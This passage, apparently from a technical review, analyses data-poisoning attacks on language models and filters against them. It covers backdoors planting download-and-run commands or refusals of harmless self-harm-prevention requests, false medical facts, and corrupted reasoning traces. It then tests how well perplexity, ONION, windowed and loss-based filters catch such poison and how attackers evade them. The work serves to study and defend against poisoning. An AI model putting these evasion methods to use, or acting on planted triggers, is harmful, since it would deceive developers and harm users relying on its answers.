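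The comparison between the triggers is less reliable because the prompts differed in more than the trigger. The prompts with company file paths were requests to set something up, and one example in the paper is an explicit request for a remote setup script. For the rare string, Hu and colleagues deliberately excluded requests to download or install things. A command that downloads and runs a script fits naturally in an answer to a setup request but is out of place in answers to the other prompts, which may explain some of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5%. The tests for misfires also did not include setup requests with another company's file path, so they don't show how closely the backdoor was tied to the company's name.

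With the trigger and test prompts held fixed, declarations and demonstrations produce very different results. Hu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach a habit of replying, which later training overwrites, while declarations teach something more like a belief, which clean training on computer use does not contradict and so leaves in place.

This is a backdoor written as a false fact. It closely resembles knowledge-based poisoning, because the documents state a falsehood in plain prose and the model later acts on it. The test that separates the two is whether honest text would work against the poison. The web is full of correct statements about tomatoes, but nobody has published a correction to a setup rule that the attacker made up, so the model has no earlier knowledge for the falsehood to overcome.

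Declarations also lack the chat-transcript markers that a filter could search for, but removing those markers doesn't always help the attacker. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, poison in chat format still shifted the model's preference between companies by 2.6 percentage points after clean fine-tuning. The same kind of poison without markers had no remaining effect. This is limited evidence, because the shift was small and the payload was a mild preference instead of a command.

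Hu and colleagues argue that declarations with an ordinary trigger leave little for a data filter to find, but they did not run any filters. One reason to doubt the claim is that every poisoned document contains the same command with the same web address. Hu and colleagues report that 0.01% of the corpus was 50,000 documents, which implies about 500,000 at the 0.1% rate. An obscure address that appears half a million times, always in a command to download and run something, is a very large trace. An attacker could hide it better by using fewer documents, but the attack weakened sharply when they tried this. With 250 documents, the number that sufficed for gibberish, it never succeeded.

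### Are backdoors easy to spot?

Whether an unnatural-looking trigger makes a backdoor easy to find depends on who is scanning, what they are scanning for and how much data they have. A common view is that it does. You and Lowd, for instance, write that human annotators can easily detect and remove the unnatural texts that many earlier attacks produce.

Developers' usual data cleaning does little to separate poisoned examples from clean ones. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) took poisoned examples from three published attacks and ran them, alongside the clean originals, through reconstructions of well-known data-cleaning pipelines. The attacks targeted film reviews, computer code and preference-training data. In every comparison, the poisoned and clean versions survived at rates within 6.4 percentage points of each other. Under one pipeline, the poisoned preference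 data was more likely to survive than the clean data.

The film reviews contained a rare-word trigger, which should be the easiest kind to catch. None of the three text pipelines removed more poisoned reviews than clean ones. When Zhang and colleagues applied a set of individual filters instead, the poisoned reviews' survival rate was 3.4 points lower than the clean reviews', entirely because of a perplexity filter that the published pipelines leave out. The pipelines are designed to remove spam and badly formatted pages, so a search built to find poisoned text might still work, but routine filtering can't be relied on to remove it.

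A purpose-built search works best on rare strings in a small dataset. If a company has a few thousand fine-tuning examples and 1% of them contain the same nonsense word, a word count or an afternoon's reading should expose it. In a web-scale corpus, the same string is hard to come across, even though it is easy to recognise once seen. It is easy to find there only if the defender already has some idea what to look for, or if the attacker needs far more than 250 documents.

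The claim is partly true for fixed phrases. The students caught most of the inserted phrases, but their task was easier than that of real reviewers. A program can count repeated phrases in any dataset, but it can't distinguish triggers from common phrases.

Triggers based on sentence structure or style are mostly hard to detect, unless the style is blatant and the rest of the dataset is uniform. Searching for strings doesn't work unless the style has its own vocabulary, and the students missed between a third and two thirds of the examples even under favourable conditions. Newer work makes detection harder by spreading the signal across fluent text, and Das and colleagues suggest that this may also make the signal harder to remove from the finished model.

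When the trigger is a natural subject, scanning for it is close to useless because it looks like ordinary text. A defender has to check the output instead, looking for wrong labels or for answers about one person that all lean the same way. This works against careless attackers who use wrong labels or an obvious payload, but less well against newer attacks whose payloads look harmless in the training data.

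## False knowledge and faulty reasoning as poison

Researchers often call poison without a trigger the stealthier kind, because it leaves no string, phrase or style to search for. Xie and colleagues make this claim about their experiment on a medical model, but the numbers support it less well than the summary suggests.

### The fever experiment

Xie and colleagues used Qwen3-4B-Base, a freely available model with 4 billion parameters, and MedQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from medical board exams. They used its simplified Chinese questions, which have five options each. Their target was fever. They counted 183 of the 3,426 test questions as fever-related because the Chinese word for fever appeared in the question or its options. This rule is crude, since fever can be an incidental detail in a question about something else.

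The researchers first planted wrong answers without explanations. In one version, they took 125 fever questions and replaced each correct answer with a random wrong one. In three others, a language model swapped the names of diseases, symptoms or organs for others of the same type, so that the original answer became wrong wherever possible. They mixed each set with 2,000 correctly answered questions on other subjects and fine-tuned the target model on the mixture.

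Neither kind of swap lowered the model's score on the fever questions. The original model got 79.8% right, and it got the same score after the answer swaps and between 80.3% and 82.0% after the term swaps. Xie and colleagues call this "spot-to-spot" poisoning, in which each bad example targets the link between one question and one answer, while the model has learned an enormous number of other links in pretraining.

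Xie and colleagues then added explanations, using another language model to write new fever questions with wrong answers and short, plausible reasons for them. One question asked which pattern of fever is typical of typhoid. The correct answer is a continuous fever, but the planted answer was a remittent one, which rises and falls. The planted explanation was that bacterial toxins upset the body's temperature control and cause large swings. They mixed 125 of these questions with 1,300 correct, explained examples on other subjects, for a poison rate of 8.8%. Accuracy fell from 79.8% to 71.6% on fever questions and from 82.1% to 78.9% on all other questions.

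These results don't quite prove that the explanations made the difference. The swapped answers made up about 6% of their dataset, while the explained wrong answers made up 8.8% of theirs and had little effect when they made up only 4.6%. The clean examples also had explanations only in the second experiment. A fairer comparison would use the same 1,425 examples but leave the 125 wrong answers unexplained. The test also turned off the model's step-by-step thinking mode and required it to choose an option before writing anything else, so it measured the model's immediate choices, and the claim that the poison corrupted its reasoning is an inference.

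There is a decent theoretical reason to expect random swaps to fail, though. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) suggests that a model has more trouble learning errors it can't predict from the question. Random wrong answers follow no rule, so the model would have to memorise each one, while a coherent false system is easier to learn. In experiments on models with up to about 3 billion parameters, a learnable pattern in the choice of false answers lowered the share of probability on the correct answer from 5 points above a neutral baseline to 7 points below it. The correct answer still beat the false one that the pattern selected.

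Xie and colleagues also varied the amounts of poison and clean data:

| Poisoned examples | Correct examples | Poison rate | Fever accuracy | Accuracy on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 79.8% | 82.1% |
| 0 | 1,300 | 0% | 79.2% | 81.1% |
| 63 | 650 | 8.8% | 77.1% | 78.3% |
| 63 | 1,300 | 4.6% | 77.6% | 80.0% |
| 125 | 1,300 | 8.8% | 71.6% | 78.9% |
| 125 | 2,600 | 4.6% | 78.7% | 80.8% |
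| 250 | 1,300 | 16.1% | 73.2% | 74.2% |
| 250 | 2,600 | 8.8% | 72.7% | 76.7% |
| 500 | 1,300 | 27.8% | 66.1% | 71.1% |

They conclude that the attack needs both a minimum number and a minimum share of poisoned examples. With 63 poisoned examples, the attack was weak even when they made up 8.8% of the data, and with 125 it was weak at 4.6%. When they doubled both the poisoned and the clean examples, the effect returned. They ran short of clean examples with brief explanations, so the sets of 2,600 also include some with longer explanations, which complicates the result.

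Correct fever examples weakened the attack as well. Xie and colleagues kept the total number of correct examples at 1,300 and made some of them about fever. Accuracy on fever questions was 70.5% with 50 such examples, 72.7% with 100, 73.8% with 200 and 75.4% with 400. (They say they generated only 300, so the result for 400 is hard to explain.) Their abstract says the attack works "as long as no correct samples of the same subject appear", but it still had some effect when they did. With 100 correct fever examples, accuracy was still 7 points below the original model's. This matters because an attacker who can only add text can't remove the correct examples. Fever comes up in about 6.4% of MedQA's training questions, so a random 1,300 would include roughly 84.

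The attack had no visible effect on a smaller model with 1.7 billion parameters. Even with 500 poisoned examples, its fever accuracy stayed at 65.6%. Xie and colleagues think this model knew so little medicine that the correct material in the dataset made up for the poison.

### How much of the drop is chance?

A score on 183 questions is imprecise. If two models score p₁ and p₂ on n questions each, the standard error of the difference between them is roughly:

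SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

For the fever questions, the standard error of the drop is √(0.798 × 0.202/183 + 0.716 × 0.284/183), or about 4.5 percentage points. The drop of 8.2 points is 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of about 2 for statistical significance. For the other 3,243 questions, the standard error is about 1 point, so the drop of 3.2 points is 3.3 standard errors. The evidence is therefore stronger for the side effect than for the intended effect.

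The harm from false training data should also be measured against a model fine-tuned on correct data rather than against the original model, because fine-tuning on correct examples can also make a model worse at other things, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) taught a 9-billion-parameter model false capital cities. Its score on a broad exam fell 4.39 points below the original model's, but was only 0.31 points below that of a model trained in the same way on true capitals.

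Xie and colleagues did fine-tune a model on the 1,300 correct examples alone, and that is the better comparison:

| Baseline | Fever drop | Standard errors | Drop on other questions | Standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8.2 points | 1.8 | 3.2 points | 3.3 |
| Correct examples only | 7.6 points | 1.7 | 2.2 points | 2.2 |

The attack is meant to damage one subject and spare the rest, so the relevant measure is how much more accuracy fell on fever than on other subjects. Compared with the correct-only model, accuracy fell 7.6 points on fever and 2.2 points on the rest. The difference is 5.4 points with a standard error of 4.6, so it could easily be due to chance.

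The formula is too pessimistic in treating the two scores as independent, because both models answered the same questions and probably found many of the same ones hard. The fall from 79.8% to 71.6% means 15 fewer correct answers overall. A paired test would put that drop at 2 standard errors or more if at most 56 answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Xie and colleagues don't report how many changed.

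It is also too optimistic because it leaves out the randomness of training and of the model's answers. Xie and colleagues report one result for each setting and sampled the answers with a fair amount of randomness. When they retested the original model on different graphics cards, without any fine-tuning, its fever score was 2.2 points lower and its score on other questions was 1.9 points lower. The 1.9-point drop is nearly as big as the side effect measured against the correct-only model.

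Still, the attack probably has some effect, since every poisoned version of the 4-billion-parameter model in the table scored below the correct-only model on fever. Xie and colleagues also repeated the experiment on inflammation, which appears in 577 test questions. With 250 poisoned examples, accuracy on those questions fell from 87.0% to 80.6%, or 3.0 standard errors. Accuracy on other questions fell by 3.5 points, which is also more than 3 standard errors. The difference between the two drops was again only about 1.2 standard errors. They report no correct-only baseline for inflammation, so forgetting may explain part of both drops. Explained falsehoods probably make a model less accurate, but it is less certain that they do so mainly on the subject the attacker chose.

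### Is it stealthier than a backdoor?

Xie and colleagues judged stealth by the number of poisoned examples, the poison rate and accuracy on subjects the attack doesn't target, but did not run a detector. An earlier medical paper, *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* (Das, Tariq and colleagues, 2024), also judged stealth by proxies, such as the fluency and coherence of the poisoned model's answers.

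Even by the three proxies that Xie and colleagues chose, their fever attack doesn't beat a good backdoor. It used 125 poisoned examples, not far from the 50 to 90 that Souly and colleagues needed in fine-tuning, but Souly's examples also worked at a poisoning rate of at most 0.09%, about a hundred times lower than the fever attack's 8.8%. The fever attack lowered accuracy elsewhere by 2 or 3 percentage points, while the film-review backdoors that Yang and colleagues tested lowered accuracy on clean reviews by less than 0.2 points.

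Because the poisoning rate is high, a doctor who read 30 randomly chosen examples out of the 1,425 would have about a 94% chance of seeing at least one poisoned example, but would still have to recognise the mistake.

The fever dataset also contains accidental traces of the poisoning. The clean questions came from the five-option branch of MedQA, but Xie and colleagues asked the language model for poisoned questions with four options. A short script that counts options should separate the two. In the main experiment, every example meant to be about fever was also poisoned, so sorting the data by subject would group the poisoned examples together. An attacker could easily correct the mismatch in the number of options. For inflammation, Xie and colleagues in effect did this by writing wrong answers to existing MedQA questions. They made that change because the language model kept producing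 the same questions, and a program can detect such repetition.

Their argument is stronger against the backdoors they mention, which use triggers such as "mn" and "cf". A search for rare strings would find those triggers, but it would miss both the fever poison and a backdoor triggered by a politician's name.

The poisoning may be harder to detect in the finished model than its test scores suggest. A developer would probably notice that overall accuracy had fallen from 82.0% to 78.5%, but could reasonably blame forgetting and never suspect an attack. Fine-tuning on correct examples with longer explanations gave almost the same overall accuracy, 78.4%, and very long correct explanations reduced fever accuracy to 68.9%, lower than in the main poisoning experiment. A hospital that tested the model on 183 fever questions would face the same sampling error as Xie and colleagues, and might not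 be able to tell that anything was wrong with its answers about fever in particular.

### Why one attack needs a share and the other a number

Suppose the training data states a claim falsely F times and correctly T times, and let q be the probability that the model gives to the false version. Ignoring everything else the model learns, training tries to minimise:

−F log q − T log(1 − q)

The minimum is at q = F/(F + T), the false version's share of the statements. The model will prefer the falsehood only if F is larger than T. Anything it learned about the claim in pretraining works roughly like extra correct statements, so the attacker needs a larger F to outweigh them.

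For a new trigger such as "under a marmalade moon", T is zero, so q = F/F = 1 however much clean data there is. The attacker needs only enough poisoned examples for the model to learn the link, which fits the nearly constant number that Souly and colleagues found.

In the gardening dataset, if 100 answers say that tomatoes need shade and 50 say that they need sun, the false share is two thirds. If the number of correct answers rises to 400, the false share falls to one fifth, and the prank probably fails. The number of correct tomato answers does not affect the marmalade-moon prank.

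This is only a sketch, since fine-tuning usually stops well before it reaches the minimum, and a model can link claims that use different words. But it does show that the poison rate for a false fact should be measured as a share of the text that bears on the same claim, rather than the usual share of the whole dataset. Adding thousands of questions about roses makes the tomato poison a smaller share of the dataset without contradicting it.

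In the fever experiment, however, adding clean examples that did not mention fever seemed to weaken the attack. Xie and colleagues explain that medical subjects overlap, and that many questions containing the word "fever" test something else. Correct examples about infections or drugs can therefore support the right answer to a fever question, so a defender can dilute poison without knowing exactly what it is about.

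Tian and Rizoiu's experiments on capitals fit the formula surprisingly well. For each of 11 countries, their training data contained 465 statements of the true capital. Adding 500 statements of a false one made 52% of the statements about that capital false, and two small models each preferred the false capital in 18 of 33 cases. With 1,000 false statements, or 68%, both models preferred it every time. The number and share of false statements rose together, so the experiments don't separate the effects of the two, but the models switched at about the point where false statements outnumbered true ones.

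In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) varied the share of false statements more widely. They continued the pretraining of models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on statements about 52 well-established facts, such as which animal runs fastest. Here too, a higher share meant more false statements as well as fewer true ones. When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. At 50%, they did so 27% to 33% of the time, and at 90% or more, over 55% of the time. Even at 50%, the models still favoured the truth, presumably because of what they already knew. As the share rose, they mostly switched from correct answers to false ones rather than becoming vaguer.

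Adding more false text has diminishing returns. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on documents asserting 40 false facts. The model believed 8% of them with one document per fact, 28% with 100, and 32% with 500.

A falsehood takes less text to implant if the model has no firm knowledge that contradicts it. Tian and Rizoiu also trained a small model on Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, which falsely said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police had taken legal action of various kinds against 183 people and charged 24 over deliberately lit fires. The false passages made up 1.76% of the training tokens, yet 15 of the models' 36 answers about the fires asserted arson arrests. The figure was 3 of 36 for models trained on corrected posts and 1 of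 36 for models trained on neutral text. A small model had probably learned little about these police figures beforehand, so the posts had less existing knowledge to override than a false claim about the capital of France would.

The bushfire falsehood was also hard to reduce to one checkable detail. In a further experiment, Tian and Rizoiu wrote passages that called the charges "arrests for arson" but gave the correct number, 24, so a filter that checked only the numbers would have passed them. Models trained on these passages made the false arrest claim in 58% of their answers, compared with 67% when the passages also inflated the number.

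### Both kinds of poison in the same pipeline

Most experiments test one kind of attack, and their results are hard to compare because they use different models and data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested triggered and triggerless attacks using the same training process. For each attack, they trained a separate set of models with roughly 0.6, 1, 2, 4 and 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then turned the models into assistants with clean data, using supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimisation.

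Three of the attacks were backdoors. One made the model produce gibberish after a trigger, one made it repeat the text it had been given, which could expose a company's private instructions, and one was meant to make it comply with harmful requests. The triggerless attack, called belief manipulation, was meant to change the model's answers to 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones. A poisoned model might favour one brand of printer over another, or state that Mont Blanc is taller than Everest.

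For each comparison, Zhang and colleagues wrote 50 questions with answers, trained on 40 and kept 10 for testing. They counted the attack as successful on a test question if the model gave a higher probability to the answer the attacker wanted than to the opposite one. This criterion is lenient because a model can give the false answer the higher probability and still write neither.

After all the clean training, the results were:

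| Attack | Trigger | Effect in the finished assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of answers were gibberish when the trigger was present |
| Repeating the prompt | Yes | Above 1 billion parameters, leaked more than a hand-written attack on clean models |
| Obeying harmful requests | Yes | No measurable increase in unsafe answers |
| Belief manipulation | No | A consistent shift towards the attacker's answers, of no more than about 25 percentage points |

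The triggerless attack persisted, but it was much weaker than the gibberish backdoor. It was also harder to carry out because it had to change 100 different comparisons. If the poison was split equally among them, the share for each was about 0.001% of the training data. This is the lowest rate at which Zhang and colleagues found the gibberish attack clearly effective. They tested lower rates only for gibberish, so their headline figure of 0.001% isn't direct evidence about false beliefs. A trigger also doesn't make every payload easy to teach. Zhang and colleagues say one backdoor failed because the models couldn't give coherent answers to harmful requests even before safety training.

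Without the trigger, the models poisoned to produce gibberish gave answers with perplexity indistinguishable from that of clean models. The false beliefs needed no trigger, so they could affect anyone who asked about one of the comparisons.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the belief poison would probably get past most data filters because it is ordinary English. They did not test this, and their own poison might not have passed, because developers routinely remove duplicates. The poison made up 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, or 100 million tokens, but apparently contained only 4,000 distinct conversations. If each conversation was about 50 tokens long, the dataset contained about 500 copies of each, spread over five chat formats. A more careful attacker could paraphrase every copy, but the result would be a different dataset from the one that changed the models' beliefs.

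*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* makes the persistence result look less secure. It tested three of the same product comparisons at lower poisoning rates, with a separate model for each comparison. In the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, poison at 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1% shifted preferences by 11, 19 and 19 percentage points after pretraining. After clean fine-tuning, only 2 to 3 points remained at each rate. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the shift at the highest rate, compared with 14% for the largest.

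Such small amounts of poison may have shifted these preferences between companies so far at first because the web has no settled answer on them. Well-known facts may not be as easy to shift, although Alber and colleagues did get a model to make more medical errors by replacing 0.001% of The Pile, a large public training dataset.

### Poisoned reasoning traces

Many newer models write out a long series of steps before they answer. Developers teach this by fine-tuning them on examples that contain a question, a reasoning trace and a final answer. An attacker could corrupt the trace and leave the question and answer correct. Xie and colleagues suggest in their closing discussion that an attack with wrong explanations and correct answers would be stealthier, if it were possible.

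Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated*, had already tried something similar. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on about 1,000 clean examples plus poisoned ones. In a poisoned trace, the model starts on the right problem, then declares it equivalent to a different problem and solves that instead. For example, a trace about the last three digits of a factorial might switch to a product of Fibonacci numbers. Other examples led from Fibonacci numbers to a third problem, and others from the third to a fourth. No single example contained the whole sequence, but the model sometimes combined the steps by itself.

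The poison changed the reasoning far more than the answers. At the highest poison rate, 17.4%, the model ended up working on the wrong problem in 63.75% of its reasoning traces, but only 14% of its final answers were about a different problem. It answered 68% of the original questions correctly, compared with 73% at the lowest rate, which had no visible effect on the traces.

Foerster and colleagues give two explanations. In 17 of 680 traces, the model noticed the inconsistency and returned to the original problem. Much more often, it finished the wrong problem in its trace and then answered the original question without using the trace. Every poisoned training example paired a bad trace with a good answer, which taught the model to ignore that part of the trace. When Foerster and colleagues placed an artificial marker both before the false reasoning and at the start of the answer, the share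 of poisoned answers rose to 19.25%.

Faulty reasoning that leaves the answer correct gives a fact-checker less to find, but it also does much less damage. Xie and colleagues' wrong explanations came with wrong answers, which may be a large part of why accuracy fell. However, *Thought-Transfer* (2026), which describes a later attack on reasoning models, reports that altered reasoning traces can produce targeted effects on other tasks, which suggests that keeping the answer correct does not always limit the damage.

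Faulty traces are hard to filter because clean ones also contain false starts, detours and mistakes that the model later corrects. Foerster and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, to flag logical inconsistencies in the training examples. It flagged 63.8% of the examples in one poisoned set, but also 43.9% of the clean ones. At those rates, it would flag about 134 of 210 poisoned examples and 439 of 1,000 clean ones. Only 23% of the flagged examples would be poisoned, compared with 17% of the unfiltered data. Each check took about 45 seconds.

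## Filtering by perplexity

Perplexity is an obvious measure for filtering training data, because a program can calculate it for millions of documents, too many for people to read. It works well on clumsy triggers, such as a nonsense word in the middle of a film review, which a language model would rate as very unlikely. But a well-written falsehood doesn't necessarily have high perplexity, and in several tests the poison had lower perplexity than the clean text around it.

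### The formula and the filter

For a text of tokens x₁ to xₙ, the perplexity is:

PPL = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) )

Training lowers the sum of −log p. Dividing this sum by the number of tokens, n, gives the average surprise per token, and taking the exponential of that average gives the perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means that the text was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

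To build a filter, a developer picks a scoring model, preferably one that wasn't trained on the suspect data, and uses it to calculate the perplexity of every example. The developer then discards every example above a threshold. One way to set the threshold is to score trusted text. If 95% of that text falls below the threshold, the false-positive rate on similar clean text should be about 5%.

The filter has to score the answers as well as the questions, or it will miss attacks like the tomato prank.

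Suppose a gardening answer has 20 tokens, and the scoring model gives each a probability of 0.1. In base-10 logarithms, each token adds 1 to the sum, so the average is 1 and the perplexity is 10¹ = 10. A token with a probability of 0.01 would add 2, and one with a probability of one in a million would add 6.

| Text | Calculation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 20 ordinary tokens | 10^(20/20) | 10 |
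| 20 ordinary tokens plus a one-in-a-million trigger | 10^(26/21) | 17.3 |
| 19 ordinary tokens plus a false but plausible word at 0.01 | 10^(21/20) | 11.2 |
| 500 ordinary tokens plus the same trigger | 10^(506/501) | 10.2 |

In a real text, a strange token also makes the tokens after it harder to predict, so its effect would be somewhat larger.

The trigger adds 7.3 to the perplexity of the short text but only 0.2 to that of the long one, because perplexity averages over all the tokens. This dilution doesn't hide poison that is itself long. The gibberish documents that Souly and colleagues planted each contained several hundred random tokens. If one had 200 ordinary tokens with probabilities of about one in 10, and 600 random ones with probabilities of about one in 100,000, its perplexity would be 10^(3200/800), or 10,000. A filter would almost certainly flag it, but would also flag many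 corrupted web pages.

The false word barely raises perplexity, even in the short text. "Tomatoes fruit best in deep shade" is a fluent sentence, and fluency is only loosely related to truth. A false explanation may even lower perplexity, because once an answer has said that tomatoes need shade, the claim that direct sun scorches their flowers is easy to predict.

A scoring model that was better at predicting text about tomatoes might give "shade" a probability of one in 10,000, which would raise the perplexity from 10 to 14.1. That rise would not stand out, because ordinary text varies far more. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) tested perplexity filtering on documents planted in retrieval databases. On one question-answering dataset, the clean passages had a mean perplexity of 29.0 and a standard deviation of 101.1.

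### Removing one word at a time

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, proposed a filter that looks for individual words that don't fit. Like the test that Yang and colleagues ran on film reviews, it deletes one word at a time and recalculates the perplexity. If p₀ is the perplexity of the whole text and pᵢ is the perplexity without word i, that word's suspicion score is:

fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ

ONION scores each word by how much more smoothly the text reads without it. It then removes every word whose score is above a threshold and passes the remaining text to the model.

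In the 21-token example, deleting the trigger lowers the perplexity from 17.3 to 10, so its score is 7.3. Deleting an ordinary token raises the perplexity to 17.8, for a score of −0.5. In the 501-token text, the trigger's score falls to 0.2, which a fixed threshold might miss. The trigger is still the only token with a noticeably positive score, so a filter that ranked the words within each text would find it.

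Qi and colleagues tested ONION on single sentences from film reviews, using a rare word as the trigger and BERT as the poisoned model. ONION removed the trigger from 75.7% of the poisoned sentences. The attack succeeded on every sentence that kept the trigger but on only 18.1% of those that lost it.

Only 56.2% of the words that ONION deleted from poisoned sentences were triggers. The rest were mostly rare or unexpected in context. In a sentence about a film's soccer action, "soccer" scored 86.90, slightly more than the 86.88 that the trigger "mb" scored in another sentence.

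These mistakes do little harm when ONION is used as Qi and colleagues intended, to clean up inputs before they reach a trained model. A film review usually still sounds positive or negative after losing a word, and the model's accuracy on clean sentences fell by about one percentage point. The mistakes would matter more if a developer used ONION to filter training data and discarded every example that contained a flagged word. Based on Qi and colleagues' counts, this would have removed 78% of the poisoned sentences and 29% of the clean ones.

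ONION was much weaker when the trigger was a whole sentence. On the same film reviews, it cut the success rate of the rare-word attack by about 60 percentage points but that of the sentence attack by only 24, from 100% to about 76%. Deleting one word from a fluent sentence usually makes it read worse, so no single word looks suspicious. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that ONION also has trouble with triggers based on sentence structure or word substitution, which add no extra words.

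ONION was the most frequently tested defence in the review by Fendley and colleagues, and nearly all the attacks remained effective against it. The successful attacks used several trigger words at once, or used a grammatical phrase, style or structure as the trigger. This record is slightly unfair to ONION, because it has become a standard test and researchers have designed many newer attacks to evade it, whereas an attacker who knows nothing about it might do worse.

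Researchers who report beating ONION sometimes understate how well it works. In *Learning to Poison Large Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Qiang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used a computer search to find an ordinary-looking word that works as a trigger when it appears at the end of a text. Adding this word raised the perplexity of film reviews only slightly, and they conclude that ONION is ineffective against it on most models, especially for judging sentiment.

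Their own results are more mixed. On a task of sorting requests by subject, the trigger cut four models' accuracy from over 90% to between 7.5% and 20%, and ONION restored it to between 85% and 92%. On film reviews, the trigger made the models call almost every negative review positive. ONION raised one model's accuracy on those reviews from 0.9% to 93%, but the other three reached only about 50%. It also cut one of those three models' accuracy on positive reviews from 100% to 52%. A word-by-word search can therefore work even when the perplexity of the whole text rises only slightly.

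Screening requests with ONION does nothing against knowledge-based poisoning, which has no trigger to find. A developer could run ONION on the training data instead, but deleting "shade" from "Tomatoes fruit best in deep shade" leaves an unfinished sentence, so the false word would probably get a negative score and stay in the data.

### Averaging over a short window

A filter can also avoid dilution by calculating perplexity over a few neighbouring tokens at a time and flagging any text with a sharp peak. In the worked example, a three-token window containing the trigger and two ordinary tokens has a perplexity of 10^(8/3), or 464, whether the whole text has 21 tokens or 501. The false but plausible word produces a peak of only 10^(4/3), or 21.5, so the filter can still miss fluent poison.

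Measuring perplexity in windows also creates more chances for a false alarm. A text of 500 tokens contains 498 three-token windows, and an unusual surname in any of them could get the whole text flagged.

*Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) uses a related method for retrieved documents. It compares the perplexity of different parts of a document, on the theory that perplexity varies more within poisoned text than within ordinary text. It sets its thresholds from the range of scores in clean text. This comparison would miss a document whose parts have equally high perplexity, so the method adds a second test to catch such documents.

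Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, tested a window filter on training data. Their attack inserts a short message into otherwise normal answers on unrelated subjects. The poisoned model is meant to repeat the message in its ordinary output and so spread it to any model trained on that output. In one example, an insult to a politician interrupts a sentence about visiting a Maasai village.

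Their filter averages perplexity over windows of three, five or seven tokens and flags an example if any average exceeds a fixed threshold. The table shows the share of poisoned examples the filter caught with the shortest and longest windows. The false-positive rate was 13.6% with the three-token window and 4.8% with the seven-token window.

| How the attack placed the message | Caught, three tokens | Caught, seven tokens |
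|---|---|---|
| At a random point | 87.2% | 40.8% |
| At a point chosen to help it spread | 45.6% | 19.6% |
| At a chosen point, with linking text written by a language model | 29.2% | 11.6% |

In a test where half the examples were poisoned, the three-token filter classified 86.8% of examples correctly for the random placement. Liang and colleagues poisoned only 2% of the data in their attacks. At that rate, in a dataset of 10,000 examples, the filter would flag about 174 of the 200 poisoned examples and 1,333 of the 9,800 clean ones, so about 12% of its flags would be correct. Against the version with linking text, about 4% of its flags would be correct, which is only twice the share of poison in the unfiltered data.

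The seven-token filter caught less poison at every level of disguise, but it also flagged far fewer clean examples. A developer would need to compare the two filters at the same false-positive rate to tell which is better.

Adding a sentence or two of linking text that leads into the message helped the attacker more than choosing answers on subjects closer to the message, because the filter reacts to abrupt transitions. Choosing closer subjects made little difference, with the three-token filter catching 49.2% of those examples instead of 45.6%.

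### Looking for high training loss

Developers can also score the data with the model they are training. Wan and colleagues filtered their data by training loss, which is the average of −log p over the tokens of the answer, given the question. This loss is the logarithm of the answer's perplexity. It depends on how well the answer fits the question, so it can be high for a wrong answer written in perfect English. For example, a model that has learned to judge film reviews should assign a high loss to the label "positive" on a hostile review.

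In one experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model was trained for two epochs, or complete passes through the data, on a set that contained 100 wrongly labelled James Bond examples. All the training examples were then ranked by loss, and discarding the 6.3% with the highest loss removed half of the poisoned ones. After retraining on the remaining data, the model misjudged 35.2% of negative texts that mentioned James Bond, compared with 92.8% after the full ten epochs without a filter. Its accuracy on clean data fell by 3 percentage points.

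Their training set had roughly 5,000 examples, so the filter removed about 320, of which 50 were poisoned. For a fine-tuning dataset, that is a manageable list for a human reviewer. But the result depends heavily on when the developer measures the loss:

| Training before measuring the loss | Data removed to eliminate half the poison |
|---|---|
| None | 22.4% |
| Two epochs | 6.3% |
| Six epochs | 53.2% |

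Before fine-tuning, the model had not learned the task well, so many clean examples had high loss too. After two epochs, it had learned the task but not yet the backdoor, which worked only 21.4% of the time. After six epochs, it had also learned the backdoor, so the poisoned examples no longer had high loss. By then the filter was slightly worse than removing examples at random, which would eliminate half the poison by discarding about 50% of the data.

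A developer who doesn't know whether the data contains poison can't tell when the filter is working best. Wan and colleagues could tell because they had planted the poison themselves.

### When the poison looks cleaner than the clean data

A filter that performs worse than chance may detect poisoned data well if its ranking is reversed. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) provide examples in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*. They built poisoned fine-tuning data that also raises a model's score on a standard test, which gives developers a reason to use it.

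They tested filters on three backdoors. In MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, the trigger was a particular way of labelling the options, and the payload was to choose option A. In a set of tweets, any text about AI got the label "negative". In FalseReject, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, the poisoned answers refused requests about two subjects, one of which was preventing self-harm.

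For the perplexity filter, they used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to score the inputs only:

| Dataset | Median perplexity, clean | Median perplexity, poisoned | AUROC | Poison caught at a 5% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 24.65 | 20.70 | 0.414 | 2.8% |
| Tweets | 233.11 | 59.01 | 0.098 | 0% |
| FalseReject | 92.39 | 34.76 | 0.084 | 0% |

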